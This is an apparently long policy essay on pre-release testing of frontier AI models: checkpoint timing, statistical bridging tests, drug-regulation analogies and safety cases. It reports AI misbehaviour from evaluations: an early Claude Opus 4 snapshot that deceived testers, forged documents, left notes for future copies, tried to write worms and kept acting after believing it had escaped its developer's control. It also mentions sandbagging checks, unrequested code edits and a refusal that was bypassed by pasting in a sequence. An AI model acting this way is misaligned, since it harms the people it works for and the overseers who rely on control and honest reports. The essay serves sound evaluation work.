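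SecureBio's results contain a possible example. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2% on a test of rare biological knowledge, with a stated margin of 0.6 points. In June, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on the same test, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a GPT-5.5 score of around 59%. The gap of about six points between the two GPT-5.5 scores is about ten times the stated margin. The later score may come from the released version, from different test software or from different handling of refusals.

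### Early versions without early access

METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for the week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. It ran quick experiments on autonomy and AI research tasks, using software tuned for a different model, o1. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of around 30 minutes, and the model's other results fell between those of GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results, which agreed with METR's.

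Under this arrangement, METR examined an older version of the model in the last week before launch, when its findings could hardly change anything. The main disadvantage of testing a checkpoint is that it is older than the released model, and the main advantage is that it saves time, but only if the testers get it while the developer is still training.

OpenAI made fuller use of checkpoints in its own tests. It ran automated tests throughout GPT-4.5's training and on early post-trained checkpoints, then repeated them on the launched model. The final run covered changes since the earlier checkpoints, at least for abilities the tests could measure.

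In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had for safety tests from months to days. People familiar with the process also told the newspaper that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints rather than the versions it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the models it launched, and that automation had made its testing more efficient.

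Automation can shorten the tests that a computer can score, but it helps much less when experts are looking for an attack nobody has thought of. An outsider can't judge whether the two checkpoints were "essentially the same" unless OpenAI shows how it compared them, for instance by publishing scores for both.

Testers have sometimes had early versions for much longer. According to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, quoted by miclchen, outside testers received snapshots from different stages of training and safety work beginning in early March 2024, about two and a half months before the model launched on 13 May. For GPT-5, Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks attacking multiple checkpoints of the reasoning version, with more than 70 experts. A team that sees several versions can check whether an attack that worked on one still works on the next. Microsoft's testing was not independent, because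 Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, and few outside groups could assign 70 people to one model.

OpenAI described the tested versions more precisely for GPT-5.5, in April 2026. CAISI and UK AISI each got a checkpoint that OpenAI called representative of the launch version, plus one with reduced refusals. CAISI's cyber experts used the representative checkpoint and switched to the reduced-refusal one when it refused. This is sensible because it keeps most of the test on the version closer to what customers will get.

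SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April and ran its benchmarks only on the later one. Three biologists also talked with both checkpoints for about 22 hours in total. Some of these conversations revealed behavior a benchmark would miss. For example, a checkpoint refused to write out an exact DNA sequence but supplied exact changes to a virus once a biologist had pasted in the sequence. OpenAI acknowledged that both checkpoints differed slightly from the deployed model, and SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on that version and report any differences as needed. Ideally the contract would require the rerun on a set date and publication of the result even if nothing has changed.

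### The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for deception and sabotage before the model's release in May 2025. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue some goal at any cost. In these scenarios, the snapshot deceived people more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms, although Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release the snapshot to customers or use it inside the company.

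Anthropic had already seen much of this in its own tests. It attributed most of the problem to a broader fault in the snapshot, which followed harmful system prompts far too readily. (System prompts are the standing instructions a business gives a model before a conversation starts.) While investigating, staff found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes to the training.

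Anthropic released the final model without Apollo's test results for that version. It relied on its own automated audits, in which another AI model plays out scenarios with the model under test. Anthropic judged that the final model behaved roughly like its other deployed models in scenarios similar to Apollo's. It also compared early and final versions on a test in which the system prompt asks the model to deceive customers, for example to sell sham medical products. The early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as previous Claude models.

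Anthropic retested the behavior itself, without having Apollo retest the model. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised Anthropic for publishing the risks at all, but called it strange to pay for such a warning and then not bring Apollo back for the final version. The criticism seems right, because Anthropic had hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, and the released model went without that check. Anthropic's own tests are still evidence that the fix worked, and stronger evidence than a bare assurance.

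Repeating a test after a large repair can also reveal faults that the first test missed. When a model has one glaring fault, testers run into it everywhere and have little time left to look for others. Anthropic thought obedience to the system prompt explained most of Apollo's results but not all of them, so some of the scheming Apollo saw may have had a subtler cause. Apollo could have looked for that cause much more easily once the main fault was fixed.

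The case still supports testing early, because the tests on early snapshots led to the discovery of the missing dataset in time to put it back. Another fault shows what can happen when a fix comes late. If Claude Opus 4 believed it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's control, it would generally carry on. Anthropic added targeted training against this only very late, and the released model still largely had the problem. Anthropic didn't consider it an immediate threat, because the model rarely started such attempts and the company trusted its security to stop them.

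### Three successes out of ten, then six

UK AISI tests models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. OpenAI reports that an expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete the attack, and that the network lacks active defenses. Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic restricted access, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI also tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10.

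The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. Suppose the two checkpoints are equally good, and that between them they have 9 successes in 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to distribute the 9 successes over the 20 attempts. In 62,120 of them the split is at least as uneven as 3 and 6, in either direction:

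p = 62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time, so the counts alone don't establish that the newer one was better.

The results also don't establish that the two checkpoints were equally capable, and a developer who relied on the first result would have been taking a risk. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the first test was compatible with a rate of 60%. If the pass mark had been success in fewer than half of the attempts, the earlier checkpoint would have passed and the newer one would have failed. In the formula for the safety buffer, measurement error alone would be about 35 percentage points, which leaves hardly any room for growth or better elicitation.

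The same problem affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 completed the network in 1 of 10 attempts. By the same test, the difference between 1 and 3 successes has a p-value of 0.58, so rankings based on such counts mostly reflect chance.

More attempts would help, but testers would need about 50 with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. They can also learn more from each attempt by counting how many of the 32 steps the model completes. A checkpoint that fails at step 30 is much closer to success than one that fails at step 5, and testers may see this progress several tests before the first complete attack. The Frontier Model Forum says developers have begun to explore this kind of partial-credit scoring.

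### Risks before release

A developer's staff often use a model long before customers do. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a test timed for public release therefore misses several dangers: thieves may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals its developers didn't intend, for instance by sabotaging research while it works inside the company. METR still considers pre-release tests necessary, but wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

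The argument has become more practical since then: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened during one of OpenAI's internal exercises.

Early tests can show when a model has become worth stealing, so that the developer can improve security in time, but they can't stop a theft. They can also help the developer decide which employees get access, to limit misuse. They are most useful for unintended behavior, including abilities that would let a model act on its own or deceive its testers. The Forum puts these abilities among those to check early, whereas tests for misuse by people with few resources can wait because such misuse generally requires wide release.

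OpenAI has tried a test designed for internal use. It took records of coding work in which its staff had used GPT-5.4 Thinking and a pre-final version of GPT-5.5, cut each record off partway, and had the two models continue from there. A simulator replaced the real tools so that nothing could break. Another model, asked to tell real records from simulated ones, picked the real one only 52.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, mainly in minor ways such as changing code when a user had only asked a question. The rate of serious misbehavior was 0.01% for both models, and no case reached the highest severity level.

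OpenAI plans to use the method before future large internal deployments. It could only partly do this with GPT-5.5, because some of the records came from staff already using an early version of that model. The first version that employees use widely will always lack records of its own, so the test has to start from the previous model's records.

For a developer that uses its own models heavily, this benefit may be worth more than the days saved before release. But a developer that tests checkpoints only to speed up the launch will schedule the tests by counting back from the launch date, and employees may have been using the model for weeks before the tests run. The day before wide internal access should therefore be a separate trigger point for testing, and a named person should be able to postpone that access.

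### What early testing costs

Testing checkpoints increases the total amount of testing the developer has to do. Running a two-day automated set every two weeks for three months takes about 12 days of machine time and staff attention, although none of it need delay the release. Testers also spend time on faults that the developer would have fixed anyway. An outside group with a small staff may have to choose between testing three checkpoints of one model and testing the final versions of three models. The final versions are usually the better choice if the goal is assurance about what people actually use.

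Testing checkpoints also makes secrecy harder. Outsiders learn about a product months before its announcement, and each version without safeguards is dangerous if someone steals the login details. The developer can limit these risks by keeping the weights on its own machines, opening access only for the agreed hours and deleting the connection afterward.

Forgetting which version a result came from weakens assurance more than anything else. A report should identify the checkpoint, the date it was saved, whether it had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and which filters were on during the test. If it gives only the model's name and a score, readers can't tell whether the score applies to any version customers can use.

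Other signs of failure take longer to appear. The trigger may never fire, even for a model the developer advertises as a large advance. This suggests that the test has become too easy or the action score too high. Growth may exceed the expected figure at two tests in a row while the buffer stays the same. Testers may keep getting old checkpoints in the final week, as METR did with GPT-4.5. Perhaps the worst sign is a trigger that fires and changes nothing, because the developer then has a written record that it knew about the danger and carried on.

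## Checking that the final model matches the one that was tested

Testing a late checkpoint shortens the delay by 20 working days in the invented example, but only if the results still hold for the released model. Testers check this with a bridging test, in which they run the same short, fixed set of tasks on the checkpoint and the final model. If the scores are close enough, the full results from the checkpoint count as evidence about the final model.

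Neither the bridging test nor the ten days of safeguard tests can start until the final model exists. If the two run side by side, the bridging test adds nothing to the delay, but it should go first in case it fails. If a three-day bridging test fails and the testers then repeat the 20 days of capability tests, the report arrives on day 28 instead of day 15, and the release slips by 13 working days.

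### Which changes call for which tests

| Change after the test | Capability tests | Propensity tests | Safeguard tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Further reinforcement learning | Bridging test; full repeat if the training covered a related skill | Full repeat | Full repeat |
| New tools, such as a browser or a code runner | Repeat the tasks that the tool could help with | Repeat with the tool available | Repeat, including attacks that arrive through the tool |
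| A longer reasoning budget (how much the model may write before it answers) | Repeat at the new budget | Bridging test | Bridging test |
| Changed system instructions | Usually none, since testers write their own | Repeat | Repeat the tests of refusals |
| Altered filters | None | None | Full repeat |

New tools or a longer reasoning budget may let a model do much more, even though only further training changes its weights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) therefore lists further post-training, additional tools and more computing per answer as examples of changes that can oblige a developer to update its safety report. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. OpenAI's own examples are further post-training and riskier integrations, and it may run lighter tests when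 it releases an updated model.

The question can also come up after launch, when a company builds a new product on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and on 29 September the company added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI describes dots as built on existing capabilities, but an agent that runs all the time has more opportunities to do damage than a model that answers one question at a time, so a test result from a short chat may not apply to it.

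System instructions mostly affect behavior. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. A developer that trims those instructions after the tests could lose some of that improvement.

Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. One capability test of the bare model can serve both products, but each needs its own safeguard tests, so filters belong in a separate row.

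### Running the comparison

1. Record what the testers had. The record should include a hash of the weights, the system instructions, the tools, the reasoning budget, the version of each filter and the version of the test software.
2. Log every later change, with its date and purpose. A side-by-side description of the two versions is easier to check than a list of edits.
3. Run the fixed set on both versions at the same time, with the same software. The developer has to keep the old checkpoint available for this.
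4. Compare the difference with a margin that the parties wrote into the protocol before training ended.
5. If the difference exceeds the margin, repeat the full test for that threat.

Retesting the old checkpoint alongside the final model is more reliable than reusing its earlier score, because the test may have changed in the meantime. OpenAI says that its graders, datasets and policies change over time, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. It also had to correct Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after publication, because it had misconfigured the test. If such an error affects only one of the two scores being compared, it looks like a change in the model.

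A task that the checkpoint always solves can't show whether the final model is more capable, so the set should consist of tasks the checkpoint fails or solves only sometimes. To test safeguards, the testers also need new attacks. OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse) found in earlier testing periods, which is a good way to catch old faults that return. But OpenAI points out that older models score badly on its fixed set of jailbreaks because the set was designed to break them. A new version can look safer on such a set just because nobody has searched for its own weaknesses yet.

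The margin has to fit inside the safety buffer. Suppose a score of 60% is dangerous, the checkpoint would score 45% with full elicitation, and measurement error takes up five of the 15 points between them. The margin can then be at most ten points.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the checkpoint succeeds in 15 of 50 runs and the final model in 20 of 50. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.29, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. But the final model scored ten percentage points higher, and the data are compatible with a true rise of up to about 26 points, so the test doesn't establish that the two versions match. A developer that relies on this kind of result also has an incentive to do fewer runs, because a smaller test is less likely to find a difference.

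A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one, puts the burden of proof the other way round. The testers assume that the final model is more dangerous by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out. For a checkpoint that succeeds 30% of the time and a margin of ten percentage points, each version needs this many runs:

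n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.10² ≈ 260

The value 1.645 means that a model whose true success rate has risen by ten points has at most a 5% chance of passing, and 0.842 means that an unchanged model has an 80% chance. If the checkpoint succeeds in 78 of its 260 runs, the final model passes with up to 86 successes.

| Success rate of checkpoint and final model | Margin | Runs per version |
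| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% and 30% | 20 points | 65 |
| 30% and 30% | 10 points | 260 |
| 30% and 30% | 5 points | 1,039 |
| 30% and 33% | 10 points | 544 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because further training usually makes a model slightly better. With 260 runs per version, a model that has gained three points would pass about half the time. Even an unchanged model fails one test in five, so if the testers bridge five threats, it has a 67% chance of failing at least one. With 455 runs per version, that chance falls to 23%.

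These numbers are manageable for short automated tasks. Comparing two versions takes 520 runs. With 20 running at once, the comparison takes 13 hours if each run lasts half an hour. If each run lasts 24 hours, it takes 26 days, which is longer than the full test it was meant to replace.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because some of the chance variation comes from the tasks themselves. If the versions get different results on only 20% of the tasks, about 124 tasks are enough to rule out a ten-point rise.

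Rare behavior is much harder to bridge. To rule out a doubling of serious misbehavior from 0.01% of tasks to 0.02%, testers would need about 124,000 runs per version. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work for Astra used more than 54,000 tasks, which is a large number for the field. This difficulty is one reason to repeat propensity tests on the final model rather than bridge them, although a repeat may not find such rare behavior either.

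### Tests that can run only ten times

With ten runs per version and a success rate of 30%, testers can reliably rule out only rises of about 51 points or more. If both versions succeed in three runs out of ten, the final model's true success rate could still be about 34 points higher. If the test allows a rise of no more than ten points, the final model could pass only by succeeding at most once, which an equally good model would rarely do. Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded three and six times in a test of this kind, a simulated network attack.

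Counting completed steps helps here too. Suppose the number of steps a model completes in that 32-step attack has a standard deviation of six across runs. Ten runs per version can rule out a rise of about seven steps, a little over a fifth of the attack. This comparison is still coarse, and it assumes that the steps are similarly difficult. A model that used to stop at a hard problem in step 20 may complete all the later steps once it solves that problem.

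Experts can look for such obstacles in the transcripts. The organizers pair transcripts from the two versions, hide which is which, and ask an expert which attacker was more skilled. If the versions were equally skilled, the expert would pick the final model in nine or more of ten pairs only about 1% of the time. An even split doesn't show that the versions are equally skilled, for the same reason as before. The expert's notes may be more useful than the count. If the checkpoint failed every time because it couldn't write one kind of exploit, and the later training included a lot of exploit writing, the organizers shouldn't trust the old result, whatever the ten new runs show.

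The remaining option is a wider safety buffer. If the comparison can't exclude a rise of 30 points, the buffer has to include those 30 points, which will often put a model near the frontier over the limit. The developer then has to rely on safeguards. For the most expensive tests, this may be the quickest way to a defensible release, provided the safeguards are good enough.

### What drug makers do when the factory changes

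Biological drugs are usually proteins made by living cells, and a new factory or a larger tank can subtly change the product. A company that changes its process wants to keep relying on the trials it ran with the old one. The international guideline ICH Q5E, which the European Medicines Agency published as *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005), sets out how to justify doing so.

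The new product doesn't have to be identical to the old one. It has to be "highly similar", and the company must know enough about the drug to predict that any remaining differences won't harm its safety or effectiveness. The company compares the products against predefined criteria. It begins with laboratory studies and adds animal or human studies only as necessary, a sequence that the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on comparability of biotechnology-derived medicinal products* (2007) also describes. Q5E lists five possible outcomes, and each has a fairly close equivalent for an AI model:

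| Outcome for the drug | What follows | Equivalent for a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The products are highly similar | The old data still apply | The rise is within the margin, so the earlier results stand |
| They look similar, but the tests are too weak to show relevant differences | The company considers more or different tests | There were too few runs, so the testers run more |
| There are differences, but the company can justify that they are harmless | The old data still apply | Transcripts show that the score rose only because of better formatting |
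| There are differences, and harm can't be excluded | More laboratory data probably won't help, so the company considers animal or human studies | The testers repeat the full test |
| The products are not highly similar | They are not comparable | The testers treat the final model as a new model |

AI developers are most likely to overlook the second outcome, because a weak test can produce the same written results as a sound test that found no problems.

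Q5E also warns about drift over a series of changes. If a developer makes five small updates and each raises a score by two points, every update passes a ten-point margin against the one before, but the total rise is ten points. Every update should instead be compared with the last fully tested version. Under Q5E, when a company changes its process late in development and plans no more trials, the comparison has to be as thorough as for a drug already on sale. In AI, the last changes tend to come in the days before launch, when the developer has the least time for a thorough comparison.

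A drug company usually wants the new product to match the old one, whereas an AI developer keeps training because it wants a better model, and a model that improves at coding in general may also improve at hacking. Drug makers also often know which laboratory measurements predict harm to patients, while AI testers know much less about how benchmark scores relate to real attacks. AI testers therefore have less reason to dismiss a difference as harmless.

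### The EU's rule on similarly safe models

The Code of Practice doesn't require a developer putting a model through the full assessment to duplicate parts of that model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This covers early tests of a checkpoint. The Code doesn't prescribe a method for showing that those tests still apply, but a bridging test is an obvious candidate.

The second way is a comparison with a "safe reference model". To qualify as a reference for a given risk, a model must meet these conditions:

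- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer has "sufficient visibility" into its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

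An unreleased checkpoint will therefore rarely qualify. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario" for it.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks "are all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
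- It has no known differences that "could be reasonably foreseen to result in a material increase" in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

A model that qualifies under the clause for a particular risk doesn't need outside testing for that risk, which can save weeks. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the developer shows that the large model is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them.

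The condition on scores is hard to apply as written. If two models are equally good, chance will put the new one ahead on about half of the benchmarks, and the probability that it scores higher on none of ten independent benchmarks is only about 1 in 1,000. The condition therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as negligible. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error. The condition is probably best read as a non-inferiority test, in which noisy data make it harder to qualify. Otherwise a developer could use a small, noisy benchmark to call almost any difference negligible.

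Anthropic's recent system cards use similar reasoning across models. In July 2026, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. The alignment check is necessary because alignment risk can rise even when a model doesn't advance the company's capability frontier, as happened with Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic rated its risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low.

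A reference model can also lose that status. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Any earlier verdict that relied on a comparison with a "very low" model then needs to be reviewed. Under the Code, a developer whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another one or complete the assessments it skipped. At the current pace of releases, it could launch several more models in that time.

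### Which version the system cards describe

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sensibly reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and each section names the configuration it tested. The description of Mythos 5.1 is less clear. The summary says it has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, while the section on evaluations says it has "no safeguards", so a reader can't tell from the name alone whether any filters were on during a test. Outside testers received different versions, for example with or without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

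Pooling results from several versions of a model can hide a problem in the final one. Anthropic reviewed a random sample of 1,000 transcripts to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had deliberately underperformed or refused in dangerous-capability tests. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the transcripts came from four versions: two partially trained snapshots, the final snapshot and another variant. If each version had contributed 250 transcripts and only the final snapshot had underperformed, in 4% of its transcripts, the pooled rate would have been 1%. Reporting the rate for each version would avoid this.

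Labels such as "early" are of little use without a date. According to miclchen, UK AISI received an "early snapshot" of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. That snapshot could have been a week old or a month old, and an older one would need more checks to show that its test results apply to the final model.

*Scope of testing*, a passage in OpenAI's system card for its reasoning model o1, precisely identifies a near-final checkpoint and the version released on 5 December 2024. It describes the changes between them as incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, on the same base model, and concludes that the earlier frontier tests still applied. That conclusion may well have been right, but the description of the changes can't establish it, because a model that follows instructions better may also complete more steps of an attack, even if the base model is the same.

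A developer could settle such questions by publishing the bridging test in the system card, including the two versions compared, the number of runs, the margin, when the parties set it, and the largest increase the data can't rule out. Readers have reason for doubt if the margin is dated after the first results, if the change log is empty for the last two weeks of training, or if every bridging test passed with only a few runs.

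## Submitting safety evidence in parts during training

The invented example leaves five working days for the report and the decision, which is realistic only if the reviewer already knows most of the evidence. Suppose the reviewer receives one complete file when the safeguard tests end on day 10, and needs 20 working days to read it, ask questions and check the answers. The decision then comes on day 30. The developer is otherwise ready on day 15, so the release is delayed by 15 working days, even though the parties arranged access early and ran the capability tests on a checkpoint.

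In a rolling submission, the developer submits evidence in parts as it becomes available. If the reviewer can do 15 of the 20 days of work before training ends, only five remain and the delay disappears. Drug regulators used this procedure, called rolling review, for COVID-19 vaccines.

### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU normally gives the European Medicines Agency (EMA) all its data at once. Two teams from different national agencies assess the file independently, the other agencies comment, and the company answers three rounds of questions. According to *Accelerated Development of COVID-19 Vaccines*, the regulators may take up to 210 days, or 150 if they grant an accelerated assessment. The days the company spends on its answers don't count toward these limits.

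In a rolling review, the EMA's medicines committee assesses results while the studies are still running, and the company applies once the committee decides that it has enough data. These were the main dates for the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech:

| Date in 2020 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 October | The EMA opens its rolling review |
| 7 November | A second review cycle begins |
| 18 November | The companies announce the final efficacy result of their large trial |
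| 19 November | The lead assessor signs a report on the vaccine's quality |
| 1 December | The EMA announces that it has received the application |
| 2 December | The United Kingdom announces its own authorisation |
| 21 December | The European Commission authorises the vaccine |

The companies sent laboratory data first, then clinical trial and product quality data (*Overview of approved COVID-19 vaccines in the EU*). The date of the second cycle comes from an unofficial copy of EMA's *Rapporteur Rolling Review critical assessment report* (2020), so it is less certain than the others. The Danish parliament's copy of EMA's *Quality rolling review CHMP overview and list of questions* (2020) confirms the signature on 19 November. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2021), dates its authorisation to 1 December, a day before the announcement.

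Reviewers can ask questions before they have read everything. *mRNA vaccine development during the COVID-19 pandemic*, written from the company's side, describes how the Swiss regulator sends one consolidated list of questions in an ordinary review but asks each question as it comes up in a rolling review.

When the review opened, EMA warned that the early data could not yet support a conclusion about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, because the large trials were still running. The final efficacy result came only 33 days before the authorisation. In that time the committee had to assess the trial and weigh the benefits against the risks, a step that Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *European Medicines Agency (EMA) has started Second Rolling Review Procedure* places after the formal submission. The committee never approved the laboratory data or the factory separately.

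### How much time it saved

The vaccine received authorisation 20 days after the EMA announced the application on 1 December, and 76 days after the rolling review began. If the regulators had started on 1 December and still needed 76 days, they would have finished on 15 February 2021, 56 days later than they did. Rolling review probably saved at most those 56 days, because with a complete file the specialists could have worked on more parts at once. The 134-day difference between 76 days and the usual maximum of 210 must come from other changes, such as priority over other medicines, more staff and shorter deadlines.

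Most of the time saved on COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 came from outside the regulatory review. Clinical development and approval usually take 10 to 15 years, according to *Future-Proofing European Pharmaceutical Regulatory and Market Access Practices*, but took one to two years for these vaccines. Abolishing a 210-day review would have saved only about seven months. Researchers had already worked on mRNA vaccines for more than a decade, governments ordered doses before they knew the trial results, and companies overlapped their trial phases. The virus was also spreading so fast that the large trial quickly had enough infections to measure efficacy.

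Britain also used rolling review, so the procedure can't explain why Britain was almost three weeks faster than the EU. The British regulator permitted temporary supply in an emergency, whereas the EU issued a conditional marketing authorisation, a fuller licence that had to involve all the member states.

Better estimates are hard to find. *Regulatory agilities impacting review timelines for Pfizer/BioNTech’s BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine* compared the vaccine's review times with Pfizer's standard review times and found that many of the regulators' shortcuts helped. But it collected no data on rolling review.

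### Cancer drugs, and the staff it takes

The FDA has used a similar procedure outside emergencies since 2018. In its Real-Time Oncology Review, a company sends the main results and data from a cancer trial soon after they are ready, before it finishes the full application. In July 2018 the FDA approved a new use of the breast-cancer drug Kisqali less than a month after the company applied. Its usual goal is to decide on such an application within ten months, or six under priority review.

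This makes the procedure look faster than it is, because the month excludes the time the FDA spent on the data before the application, just as the EU's 20 days exclude October and November. The FDA also chooses the easier cases for this programme, whereas a frontier AI model is closer to a hard case. It picks drugs that are likely to be a substantial improvement and have straightforward trials with easily interpreted results, such as how long patients live. The reviewers also already knew Kisqali, which the FDA had approved for another use in 2017.

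Rolling review lets work start earlier but also adds to it, because reviewers have to return to questions when new data arrive. The EMA's report on the vaccine's quality and the questions about it ran to 81 pages, and the French team alone listed separate specialists for viral safety and for laboratory studies. According to the unofficial copy, the report was dated Thursday and comments were due the following Monday, 23 November. European regulators have since described rolling review as resource-intensive, and the EMA classes it as a tool for public health emergencies.

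Taking assessors away from other medicines made sense during the pandemic, when a week's delay meant more deaths. Delaying a new AI model by a week mostly costs its developer money, so a public body such as CAISI or UK AISI would need a good reason to assign its scarce experts to one developer's file for months. A developer that wants this service should probably pay for the extra staff. The payment should go through a common fund, so that the reviewers don't depend on the developer whose model they are judging.

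### The model changes while reviewers read

The comparison with vaccines is weakest here, because Pfizer and BioNTech fixed the vaccine's formula before their large trial began. The laboratory data that reviewers read in October therefore described the same formula the Commission authorised in December. But the companies scaled up manufacturing in the meantime, so the EMA had to ask whether the commercial batches matched those in the trial.

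When the companies later adapted the vaccine to new variants of the virus, the EMA opened a new rolling review (EMA, *Start of rolling review for adapted Comirnaty COVID-19 vaccine*, 2022). Regulators were able to rely on antibody levels instead of demanding another large efficacy trial because they knew a fair amount about how antibodies relate to protection.

A model's weights, by contrast, change throughout training, as if the companies had altered the vaccine every day of the trial. A bridging test can connect the early results to the final model, but testers have no measure as informative as antibody levels for comparing the early and final versions.

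The developer should therefore submit the evidence that stays valid longest first. An analysis of who might misuse a model can stay valid for months, so it comes before the capability results. Results about propensities and safeguards come last, and reviewers can prepare for them but can't finish their review early.

### The parts and who reviews them

The table divides the 20 days of review in the invented example. The reviewers do 15 of them before training ends.

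| Part and time of delivery | Reviewers and working days | Questions likely to come back | What reopens it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training plan and threats, before the main training run | Experts on each threat; 3 days | Which new skills does the developer expect? Which threats did it leave out, and why? | A new training method, a much larger run, or an incident that reveals a new threat |
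| Early capability results, from early post-training | The outside capability testers; 4 days | How hard did the testers try? Why did one score fall? | Growth beyond the forecast |
| Late capability results, from the last weeks of training | The same testers, and one expert who hasn't seen the early results; 8 days | Which skill does the model still lack, and could a user supply it? | A failed bridging test |
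| Safeguard and propensity results, from the final model | Safeguard testers and alignment testers; 3 days | Which version of each filter was on? Did the model recognize the tests? | Any further training, and any change to the filters |
| Release plan, with the complete argument for release | A reviewer new to the file, and the person who decides; 2 days | Do all the parts describe the same model? Who can withdraw it, and how fast? | A change in the users, the tools or the monitoring |

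Reviewers can check the safeguard results in three days because they have already studied the design of the filters and tried them on an older model. If they first hear about the filters when the tests finish, three days won't be enough.

The parties also need some rules for the exchange:

- Reviewers send their questions within five working days of receiving a part, and the developer answers within five. If the developer's answer is late, the reviewers' deadline moves by the same number of days.
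- After each exchange, the reviewers mark every claim as "open", "needs another test" or "no further questions for now". They never mark a part as approved.
- Each claim names the checkpoint, tools and safeguards behind it. If the developer changes any of these, the claim becomes open again automatically.
- If nothing has changed, the reviewers can reopen a claim only by pointing to new evidence or a mistake. This protects the developer from new demands in the last week.
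- The reviewers decide when the file is complete, as the EMA's committee did. Otherwise a developer near launch can declare it complete when it runs out of time.

### Building a safety case

A developer needs a safety case, as well as test reports, to explain why a model is safe enough to release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Engineers have long written such arguments for other dangerous technology. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

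A safety case starts with a claim about a specific use, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. An invented case might argue that offering a model to the public through the developer's own servers doesn't materially raise the risk of a severe cyberattack. It could rest on four claims:

- The developer has identified the serious ways in which attackers could use the model.
- Without safeguards, the final model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attacks on well-defended networks.
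- The safeguards stop most attempts to get help with such an attack.
- The developer would detect the remaining misuse and cut off the account before the attacker could do severe damage.

The developer can write down all four claims before training and fill in the evidence later. The training plan and threat analysis support the claim about attackers, and the capability results support the one about success rates. Reviewers can see which claims still lack evidence. If the late capability results show a success rate of 30%, the developer has to show that much stronger safeguards make up for the lost claim, rather than just replace the number, and the reviewers know which of the other claims to examine again.

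Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI has a similar structure. thezvi reports that Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A reviewer could start on the claim about training long before the claim about internal use. Training data and checkpoints can provide evidence for the first, but the second can't be fully supported until employees have used the model for a while.

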